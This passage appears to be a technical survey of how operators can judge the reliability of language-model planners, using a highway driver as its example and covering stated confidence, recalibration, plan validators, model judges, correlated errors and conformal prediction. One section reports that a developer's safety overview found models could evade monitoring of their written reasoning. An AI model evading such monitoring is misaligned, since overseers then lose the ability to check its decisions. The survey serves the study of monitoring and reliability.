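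The gains were largest in mathematics, where developers train reasoning models against answers that software can check. Whether they carry over to driving is untested, but the method would require only two parallel calls per decision, each ending in an action and a number.

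## Confidence that the model states about itself

A language model that drives on a highway can state its confidence in each decision, as in "merge left, 90 percent". This takes only a few extra tokens, so an operator can ask for it every time. The number helps only if the model has a usable internal signal of its own reliability and the number reflects that signal. A model may have no signal that separates risky lane changes from safe ones, or it may have one and still write "90 percent" for both.

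### Ways of asking

Researchers have tried several ways of asking, adapted here to the driver:

- A number: the planner gives an action and the probability that it is right.
- A verbal grade: the planner picks a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", and the operator converts it to a probability.
- Several guesses: the planner lists its best two or four actions with a probability for each, and the operator uses the top one.
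- A second pass: the planner first gives only the action, and a second message asks how likely that action is to be right.
- Step by step: the planner rates each step of its reasoning, and the operator multiplies the ratings. Five steps at 90 percent give 59 percent.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested all but the last of these on factual questions. For comparison, they also asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. With GPT-4 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, that share had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the ECE was 0.20 with one guess, 0.14 with two and 0.06 with four. But the extra guesses did not improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The idea of asking for several guesses came from the finding that considering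 alternatives reduces overconfidence in people.

Phrases such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers for stating confidence, provided they were converted to the right probabilities. When Tian and colleagues converted GPT-4's phrases using a survey of how 123 people interpreted them, the expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ was 0.15. It fell to 0.03 when they used the model's actual accuracy for each phrase on other questions. Most of the error therefore came from assuming that GPT-4 used the phrases as people do.

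*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Across eight sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, most stated confidence values fell between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC of the five models, at only 0.63. Better prompts reduced the calibration error more than they improved the AUROC. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6 percent right and stated 100 percent confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but an operator could not have used the stated confidence to tell wrong answers from right ones.

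No prompt worked best in every case. A second pass in a separate chat helped GPT-4 most consistently, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Agreement among five answers from GPT-3.5 was a better signal than its stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a number given after step-by-step reasoning. Del and colleagues later found that stated confidence did better than agreement in reasoning models at moderate numbers of samples, so the older comparison is a poor guide to current planners.

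### Newer models and harder questions

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but the degree depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and published their analysis plan in advance. The models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easy ones.

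To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age. The model had to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability came from US life tables. At the hardest setting, within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34 percent, but the real probability was about 10 percent. The likely explanation is that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as the task gets harder. Reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

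If the same pattern holds in driving, the model's stated confidence will be most inflated in dense traffic at a junction, where the operator most needs it to be accurate.

The best recent models state informative confidence levels on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

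Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so its varying confidence did carry information. Some of that information was easy to provide, because a quarter of the questions asked for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and models tended to state 25 percent confidence on these. Uncertainty is much harder to recognise when judging whether a gap in traffic is safe.

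Small models often state a level of confidence that doesn't match their internal signal of how likely they are to be right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90 percent of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. The same paper cites a finding that a model's activations encode both how likely it is to be right and the confidence it will state, and that these two signals are unrelated. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration even worse.

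### Agents that predict their own success

A planner often has to estimate whether a whole task will succeed, which is harder than rating one answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied this with 100 randomly chosen programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and automated tests determined whether they succeeded. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success at different points:

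- Before the attempt, it saw the task description and could read the existing code but not run it.
- During the attempt, it saw the work so far after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps.
- After the attempt, it reviewed the finished change, called a patch. In one version it judged whether the patch was correct, and in another it first had to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
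| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate of the chance of success in the table is far too high. Gemini succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks, but its average estimate after reviewing finished patches was 77 percent. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed attempts were 70 percent or higher.

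For all three models, the estimates made before the attempt ranked the outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviews made after the attempt, although the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, the differences are not statistically significant. For GPT, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Most of the reported intervals include 0.5, so many of these estimates may rank outcomes no better than guessing.

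Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent's patch to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser failed. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45 percent, because the agent might not be able to find an exact internal name it needed. After a review of the patch, the estimate rose to 82 percent, with the comment that the logic seemed sound.

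Confidence estimates fell during the attempt in both successful and failed runs. Claude's average dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, and it dropped slightly more on tasks that eventually succeeded. An operator who stopped runs because confidence was falling would have been as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

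Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so they were more realistic but no more useful for identifying failures. Estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones for Claude (16 points versus 8) and Gemini (18 versus 5), which suggests that the search found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

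A bias towards their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's, and each model was overconfident about its own patches and the other's.

The size of these gaps probably does not carry over to driving, because the models failed most of the tasks and Michael and colleagues found the most overconfidence on hard questions, whereas a highway driver makes an acceptable choice most of the time. The effect of the prompt may carry over. An operator could ask how risky any lane change would be before the planner proposes one, and afterwards ask why the proposed change might be unsafe. Nobody has tested this on the driver's five actions.

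Self-assessment does better in other tests of agents. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, had five models complete tool-use tasks, including customer service for an airline and a shop, and then judge their own transcripts. Self-assessment was the strongest of the methods that need little computation in most settings, although comparing several complete attempts was often better. One of their self-assessment methods reads the token probability of the word "True", which a black-box user cannot do. Lin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for confidence reported repeatedly during a long task over a baseline that used only the step number.

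### Search raises confidence and running code lowers it

Many planners call tools before they decide, and the kind of tool affects the confidence they report. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. The researchers averaged the model's confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that each average covered the same questions.

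| Questions | Tool | Without tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (factual) | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (factual, several steps) | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made more of the model's answers correct, but it also made the model more confident in its wrong ones. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5 percent without search to 43.1 percent after training. An operator would find the planner's remaining errors harder to spot.

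Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, while a search almost always returns some text, even if irrelevant or false, and the model becomes more confident simply because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the tools were used on different kinds of question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of the questions. The effect of running code was also limited, as the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers was still 87 percent or more. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

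For the highway driver, looking up the usual traffic at a junction resembles a search, because it returns a result whether or not that result answers the question. Using a simulator that reports a collision two seconds after the merge is closer to running code. If the feedback explanation is right, an operator should be more suspicious of high confidence after a lookup than after a simulation.

### Correcting the numbers with past cases

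Recalibration requires a record of past decisions but no access to the model. To recalibrate stated confidence, the operator can group past decisions by the confidence stated and replace each stated number with the share of decisions in its group that turned out well. Multiplying the detector's risk scores by four in the first section was a simple case of recalibration.

Suppose two driving planners each have 200 recorded decisions. Each stated 90 percent confidence in half of its decisions and 80 percent in the other half, and each chose well 120 times.

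| | Planner A | Planner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good decisions when it stated 90% | 85 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Good decisions when it stated 80% | 35 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| ECE before correction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ECE after correction | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC before and after | 0.76 | 0.51 |

For planner A, the operator replaces 90 percent with 85 and 80 percent with 35. With the corrected numbers, the operator can let the car act in the first group and hand over in the second. For planner B, the corrected numbers are 61 and 59 percent. They are accurate on average, but the operator still cannot tell which decisions will fail. The two planners looked equally miscalibrated before the correction, and the operator could tell only from the AUROC that planner A was worth correcting.

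With many different stated values, operators usually fit a curve. Platt scaling, a common choice, uses

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × stated confidence + *b*))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the past cases. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the decisions and the AUROC stay the same. If stated confidence says almost nothing about the outcome, *a* comes out close to zero and every decision gets roughly the average success rate.

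Platt scaling brought the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews down to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that Kaddour and colleagues got by asking for bugs. But the AUROC of the ordinary reviews was only 0.58. The scaled estimates seem to have been about 35 percent for nearly every patch, so an engineer could not have used them to choose which patches to check.

A correction also depends on new cases resembling old ones. If a driving model states 90 percent confidence both on empty roads and in dense traffic, a correction fitted to a mixture of the two will give a confidence that is too low for empty roads and too high for dense traffic. The operator can fit separate corrections for light and dense traffic, which can also improve the ranking of decisions by confidence, but that improvement comes from the traffic data. Each correction needs enough recorded failures to fit, and a model that rarely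 fails provides few.

Making a model's stated confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones takes further training, which only someone with access to the weights can do. Xuan and colleagues trained small search agents with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.94 but cut accuracy from 43 to 22 percent.

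If the model has a 20 percent chance of being right and states 20 percent, its expected reward is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model has almost no incentive to attempt a hard question. Xuan and colleagues then designed a reward that is always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. With it, accuracy was 45.5 percent and the AUROC was 0.70, a smaller but more useful gain. An operator comparing two planners by their AUROC should therefore also compare their accuracy.

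### Written reasoning as a self-report

A model's explanation of its own decision, such as "the left lane is clear, so I merge", can be as unreliable as a confidence number it states. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

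Written reasoning is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. If the description lists a motorcycle in the left lane but the planner writes that the lane is clear, the operator has a good reason to block the merge, whatever confidence the planner states. The operator learns much less from sensible-sounding reasoning that mentions the motorcycle, because the reviewers in the programming study also found sensible logic in patches that failed.

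## Checks by other models, rules and plan validators

An operator can check each decision with fixed rules, a simulated run of the plan or another language model, instead of relying on the planner's own account. These checks help if they fail on different cases from the planner, or if checking a plan is easier than making one.

Checking a plan is often easier than finding one. A driver with five possible actions at each step has 5¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, almost ten million, and finding a good one may require a long search. Checking a given plan means going through its ten actions in order.

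### Running a plan step by step

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan mechanically. It needs a formal description of the task, such as one written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). For each action, the description lists preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The validator starts from the initial state and checks each action in order. If the action's preconditions hold, it applies the effects. If they don't, it stops and reports the step and the unmet preconditions. A plan is valid if every action passes and the final state meets the goal.

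Suppose the car is in the middle of three lanes, the left lane is clear, and the planner proposes "merge left, merge left, accelerate".

| Step | State before the step | Precondition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. merge left | middle lane | a clear lane to the left | holds, so the car is now in the left lane |
| 2. merge left | left lane | a clear lane to the left | fails, because there is no such lane |
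| 3. accelerate | – | – | not checked |

"Merge left" was allowed at the start, so a program that checked each action only against the initial description would have accepted the whole plan. The validator finds the error because it keeps track of what step 1 changed.

If the planner outputs only one action at a time, validation means checking that action against a rule about the current state. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the truck 30 metres ahead is travelling at 20. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so they will collide in 3 seconds. A rule that forbids "accelerate" when less than 4 seconds remain blocks the action, even if the planner's reasoning sounds sensible.

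Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used a validator to measure how often language models plan correctly. They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, including stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds, and made ten of the tasks impossible. Four models read the tasks in plain English but did not see the versions written in PDDL, a formal planning language. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt was GPT-4o reasoning step by step, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78 percent).

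Most failures were ones that a validator catches. Depending on the prompt, 46 to 64 percent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and such plans made up 89 percent of the failed plans. Only 2.5 to 9 percent of the plans ran to the end but missed the goal.

The models did worse when they acted one step at a time, solving at most 40 percent of the solvable tasks. They could look up the current state at any time, but did so before only 7 percent of their actions. In one version, a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action. Violated preconditions still ended 66 percent of the runs, compared with 67 percent without the reviewer. A program that tracks the state exactly can easily check a plan, but a language model that reads the same history as the planner can lose track of the state in the same way.

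Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a validator block inapplicable actions before the agent carries them out, though they did not test whether agents would then recover. They deliberately tested older models that do not reason at length before answering, so current planners may well produce fewer invalid plans. The method works the same way for any planner because the validator needs only the text of the plan.

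The models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts. A validator would reject any plan for such a task, but rejecting one plan does not prove that no valid plan exists. That proof requires an exhaustive search or a formal argument, and conventional planning software can do either when the task is small enough.

### What a validator cannot see

A validator checks a plan against a formal description of the world, and that description can be wrong. If a sensor misses a motorcycle in the left lane, the description lists the lane as clear and the validator approves "merge left". A rule catches this error only if it uses other data, such as a second sensor that did detect the motorcycle.

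The description can also be incomplete. If the developer never wrote a minimum gap into the preconditions for "accelerate", the validator will accept a plan that accelerates towards the truck. The car from the entry ramp is harder to account for. All the domains in the study were fully observable and deterministic, with a single agent, so nothing changed unless the planner changed it. On a highway, other drivers act too, and a plan that is valid when the validator checks it may be unsafe two seconds later.

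Translation can also introduce errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 translate their PDDL files into English and checked the results by hand, but could not rule out remaining mistakes. An operator has to translate in the other direction, from sensor data into a formal state and from the planner's sentences into actions. A phrase such as "merge once the van has passed" has no single equivalent among the five actions.

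A valid plan can still be a poor one. For example, braking to 40 km/h on an empty highway may violate no precondition, so catching it requires a cost function or someone's judgement.

### A judge that reads the context and the action

Few developers could write complete preconditions for an office chat or a shopping website. For such tasks, researchers often use a judge, a language model that reads what the planner read and grades the planner's actions.

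To build MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six simulated environments, looked for moments at which agents tend to hallucinate, and saved all the context available to the agent at each one. Each snapshot is a test case in which the model must produce the next action. Using fixed snapshots makes the test repeatable, which is difficult with full runs because they branch at random.

The snapshots cover six kinds of risk, such as a goal that cannot be reached or a click that had no effect. In one, an agent has asked a colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting. The agent cannot know this. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user.

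The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the context, the agent's reasoning and the action. It first identifies the trap in the snapshot, then scores the action 2 if it is faithful, 0 if it is hallucinated and 1 if it is in between, such as still searching for a button that does not exist. DeepSeek's reply scored 0 and Gemini's scored 2.

On 160 cases that people had also graded, o4-mini gave the same score as the human in 76 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 77 percent. On hallucinated actions alone, o4-mini was right in 79 percent of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 90 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 81 percent. The judges and the people disagreed on almost one case in four overall, though Zhang and colleagues describe the results as strong alignment. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since o4-mini at a higher temperature matched its own earlier scores only 82 to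 85 percent of the time. Errors of this size make it hard to establish small differences between models from the benchmark, such as the difference between hallucination rates of 34 percent for GPT-4o and 32 percent for Qwen2.5-32B.

False alarms are a bigger problem in deployment than in the benchmark, where every case contains a trap. Suppose the highway driver makes 3,600 decisions an hour and 1 percent of them are wrong. A judge that catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good decisions raises about 385 alarms an hour, and only 29 of them point to real errors.

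The design also makes the judge's task easier than it would be on the road:

- Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate judge prompt for each kind of risk, so the judge knows which trap to look for. An operator usually does not.
- They kept only snapshots whose context contained enough evidence for a correct decision. This excludes cases like the unseen motorcycle.
- The judge reads the agent's reasoning, which the makers of the strongest commercial models now hide or summarise.
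- Each test covers a single next step, so an error that builds up over several steps does not show.

Letting the judge choose its own criteria could remove the need to know the risk in advance. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that sees only a question and an answer. It lists criteria, gives each a weight and a score from 1 to 10, and combines them. For the claim that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, it gave factual accuracy a weight of 60 percent, found the error (the host was Switzerland) and returned a score of 1. Yang and colleagues report that the judge detects hallucinations better than earlier methods, but their results are for answers to questions. A judge of driving decisions would also need a description of the traffic.

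### A second model asked the same question

An operator can also put the original question to a different model, without showing it the planner's answer, and compare the two answers. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested how much more repeated sampling of a single model could improve hallucination detection. They trained a small neural network on labelled examples to find the best performance that agreement between samples can provide, and existing methods already came close to it. Adding answers from a second model raised this limit, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

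Calling two models for every question is expensive, so they propose calling the second only in doubtful cases:

1. Sample several answers from the main model and compute their average disagreement.
2. If it is below a low threshold, accept the answer. If it is above a high threshold, reject it.
3. Otherwise, sample the same number of answers from the second model and compute the average disagreement between the two sets. Accept the main model's answer if this figure is below a third threshold.

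For a driver that chooses from a menu, with *p* and *q* as the shares of samples in which the planner and the second model choose an action, the two measures are

disagreement within the planner's samples = 1 − Σ *p*²

disagreement between the models = 1 − Σ *p* *q*

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. If four of the planner's five samples are "merge left" and one is "decelerate", the first measure is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, which is in the doubtful range. If the second model then answers "merge left" five times, the disagreement between the models is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the car merges. If the second model instead answers "decelerate" four times and "merge left" once, the disagreement is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.68, and the system rejects the merge.

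Across three sets of questions and 20 pairs of models, Xue and colleagues report that this saves a lot of computation and still detects hallucinations well. But it misses self-consistent errors, because when the planner gives the same wrong answer five times, the system accepts it without consulting the second model. A second opinion is most valuable in these cases, so an operator could instead consult the second model about every lane change on which all five answers agree.

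### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model catches fewer of the planner's errors if both models tend to be wrong together. Suppose that each chooses a wrong action in 10 of 100 decisions, and that an error goes undetected when both choose the same wrong action. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 of 100 decisions, and if each picked at random from four wrong actions, they would agree in a quarter of those cases. The second model would then miss one in 40 of the planner's errors. If it is instead wrong in half of the cases where the planner is wrong, and picks the same wrong action in 60 percent of those, it misses three in ten.

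*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

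Using a model from another company as the checker helps only modestly. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator who pairs the two best available models may therefore get good opinions that are not very independent.

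Tan and colleagues found that a second model shared 9.6 percent of the first model's self-consistent errors. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 percent, because it is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those where the second model was right, while the 60 percent covers only cases where both were wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions with open answers, which leave far more ways to be wrong. A driver's choice among five actions is closer to a multiple-choice question.

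Random choice is a weak baseline for comparison, because nearly every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models in their set of 38 to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer, and corrected for it. They also tried to predict, from the models' text alone, which pairs fail together. They measured how much space is saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then subtracted the part of this similarity that comes from using the same characters equally often.

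On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs most similar by the compression measure and 0.086 for the most different. Similarity of meaning did not predict shared failure, which averaged 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. The compression measure could therefore help an operator choose a second model with only black-box access, but the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning. An operator with a record of past failures can directly count how often a candidate model shares them. That count should include the tempting errors that Tieman and Markou corrected for, because a crash is equally bad whatever made the wrong action tempting.

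Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three models each give a 70 percent chance to an event that then does not happen, their errors are identical even if 70 percent was the best possible forecast. Similarly, no second model could have predicted the move of the car on the entry ramp.

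Adding more models does not necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models with 80 percent accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the majority was sometimes wrong when another model was right.

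Shared errors also bias models that judge other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. This effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. The judge also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. An operator who uses a less accurate judge to supervise a stronger planner can therefore expect false alarms on the hardest decisions the planner gets right.

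### Which scorer catches which error

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) compared agreement between samples, token probabilities, judges and weighted combinations of all three. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each answered 1,000 questions from each of six collections, with 15 extra samples per question. Judges did worst. On Gemini's answers to SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge had an AUROC of only 0.51, about the same as guessing, while the best sampling method had 0.88.

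This test was hard for the judges because the prompt allowed them to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", so these old models had to assess calculations without writing out any steps. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or other prompts might do better. Their other findings may hold up better over time. The ranking of methods changed from one collection to the next, and a combination with weights tuned on graded answers came first or second on four of the six collections. Like recalibration, this tuning requires a record of past cases.

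Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, explains the changing rankings by sorting errors according to whether the model repeats the wrong answer when sampled again and whether it gives the answer's tokens a high probability.

| Type of error | Repeated samples | Token probability | Methods that can catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | vary | high | sampling, judge |
| Confabulation | vary | low | sampling, token probabilities, judge |
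| Knotted | agree | low | token probabilities, judge |
| Entrenched | agree | high | judge with independent training |

With black-box access, an operator can't tell drift from confabulation or knotted errors from entrenched ones, because the differences lie in the token probabilities. Sampling can still catch errors that vary, but errors that repeat need a check from outside the planner. Plan validators, which the table does not include, do not share a language model's training data, so they catch an entrenched error as easily as any other if a rule covers it.

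A judge can catch entrenched errors in principle, but it may not usually do so. Chauhan tested three models on four sets of questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the judges. On trivia questions answered by the small Llama-3-8B, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly ahead of sampling at 0.81. For GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, sampling, token probabilities and judges all scored between 0.65 and 0.68. This fits the finding that stronger models repeat a larger share of their errors, and the judges only partly made up for it.

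All three approaches failed on unanswerable questions. The models gave confident invented answers to about 90 percent of them, and the best method of each type had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59. The sampled answers agreed with each other, their tokens had high probabilities, and the judge models could not answer the questions either. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before scoring, so that the system declines them or looks up the missing information. On the highway, a rule could check that the description covers every neighbouring lane before the planner receives it.

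## Turning a score into a guarantee with conformal prediction

An operator can use entropy, stated confidence or a judge's grade to rank the highway driver's decisions by risk, but none of these scores gives a limit on how often the planner will miss the right action. Recalibration comes closest to giving one, but it guarantees nothing about new decisions.

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known right answers to turn any score into a set of actions. The set contains the right action at a rate the operator chooses, such as 90 percent. The method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the past ones.

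### From 99 past decisions to a cut-off

Suppose the operator has records of 99 traffic situations, will accept an error rate of 10 percent, and can see the probability that the planner gives to each of its five actions.

1. An expert labels the right action in each of the 99 situations, which are the calibration cases.
2. The operator runs the planner on each case and computes a score, 1 minus the probability of the right action. A high score means that the planner thought the right action unlikely.
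3. The operator sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. In a new situation, the operator computes 1 minus the probability for each of the five actions and keeps every action whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The right action in the new situation also has a score, although nobody knows yet which action it is. If the new situation is of the same kind as the old ones, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it does not exceed the cut-off, and the right action stays in the set.

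With *n* cases and an error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the set contains the right action. According to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), it is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which here means between 90 and 91 percent. The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. An error rate of 10 percent needs at least 9 cases and an error rate of 1 percent needs at least 99, because with fewer cases the cut-off position is beyond the end of the list.

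If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, an action stays in the set when the planner gives it a probability of at least 0.28.

| Situation | Most likely actions | Actions kept | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow truck ahead, left lane full | decelerate 0.85, idle 0.08 | decelerate | acts |
| Slow truck ahead, left lane empty | decelerate 0.50, merge left 0.42 | decelerate, merge left | asks |
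| Roadworks, unclear markings | merge right 0.27, decelerate 0.26 | none | asks |

The guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the sets become less useful. If the planner always gave each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, every score and the cut-off would be 0.8, and every set would contain all five actions. Each set would therefore include the right action, but the car would have to ask for help every time.

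### KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied this rule to language models that plan for robots. Its system, KnowNo, must handle requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds one plastic bowl and one metal bowl.

1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
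2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads the probability of each letter. Because each letter is one token, a long description does not lower an option's score.
3. The system keeps every option that passes the conformal cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if it is not there.

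Each calibration set had 400 examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. They tuned the simpler rule to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did, to see which needed more help. The figures below are from real robots, with Google's PaLM 2 as the planner.

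| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen, one step, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting food, several steps, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of runs |
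| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests, but it asked for help very often. In the sorting task, 92 percent of the runs needed a person to step in at least once, even though the target allowed one run in four to fail. The researchers made many of the requests deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would ask less.

The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot then performs it. The kitchen robot got 87 percent of its plans right but completed 76 percent of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

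In simulation, Ren and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for the set of plausible options, or for the word "certain" or "uncertain". Neither method let the user control the error rate. The conformal rule worked even with a badly biased planner. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B regardless of their content, but its plans were still right 87 percent of the time in the kitchen task because the system asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

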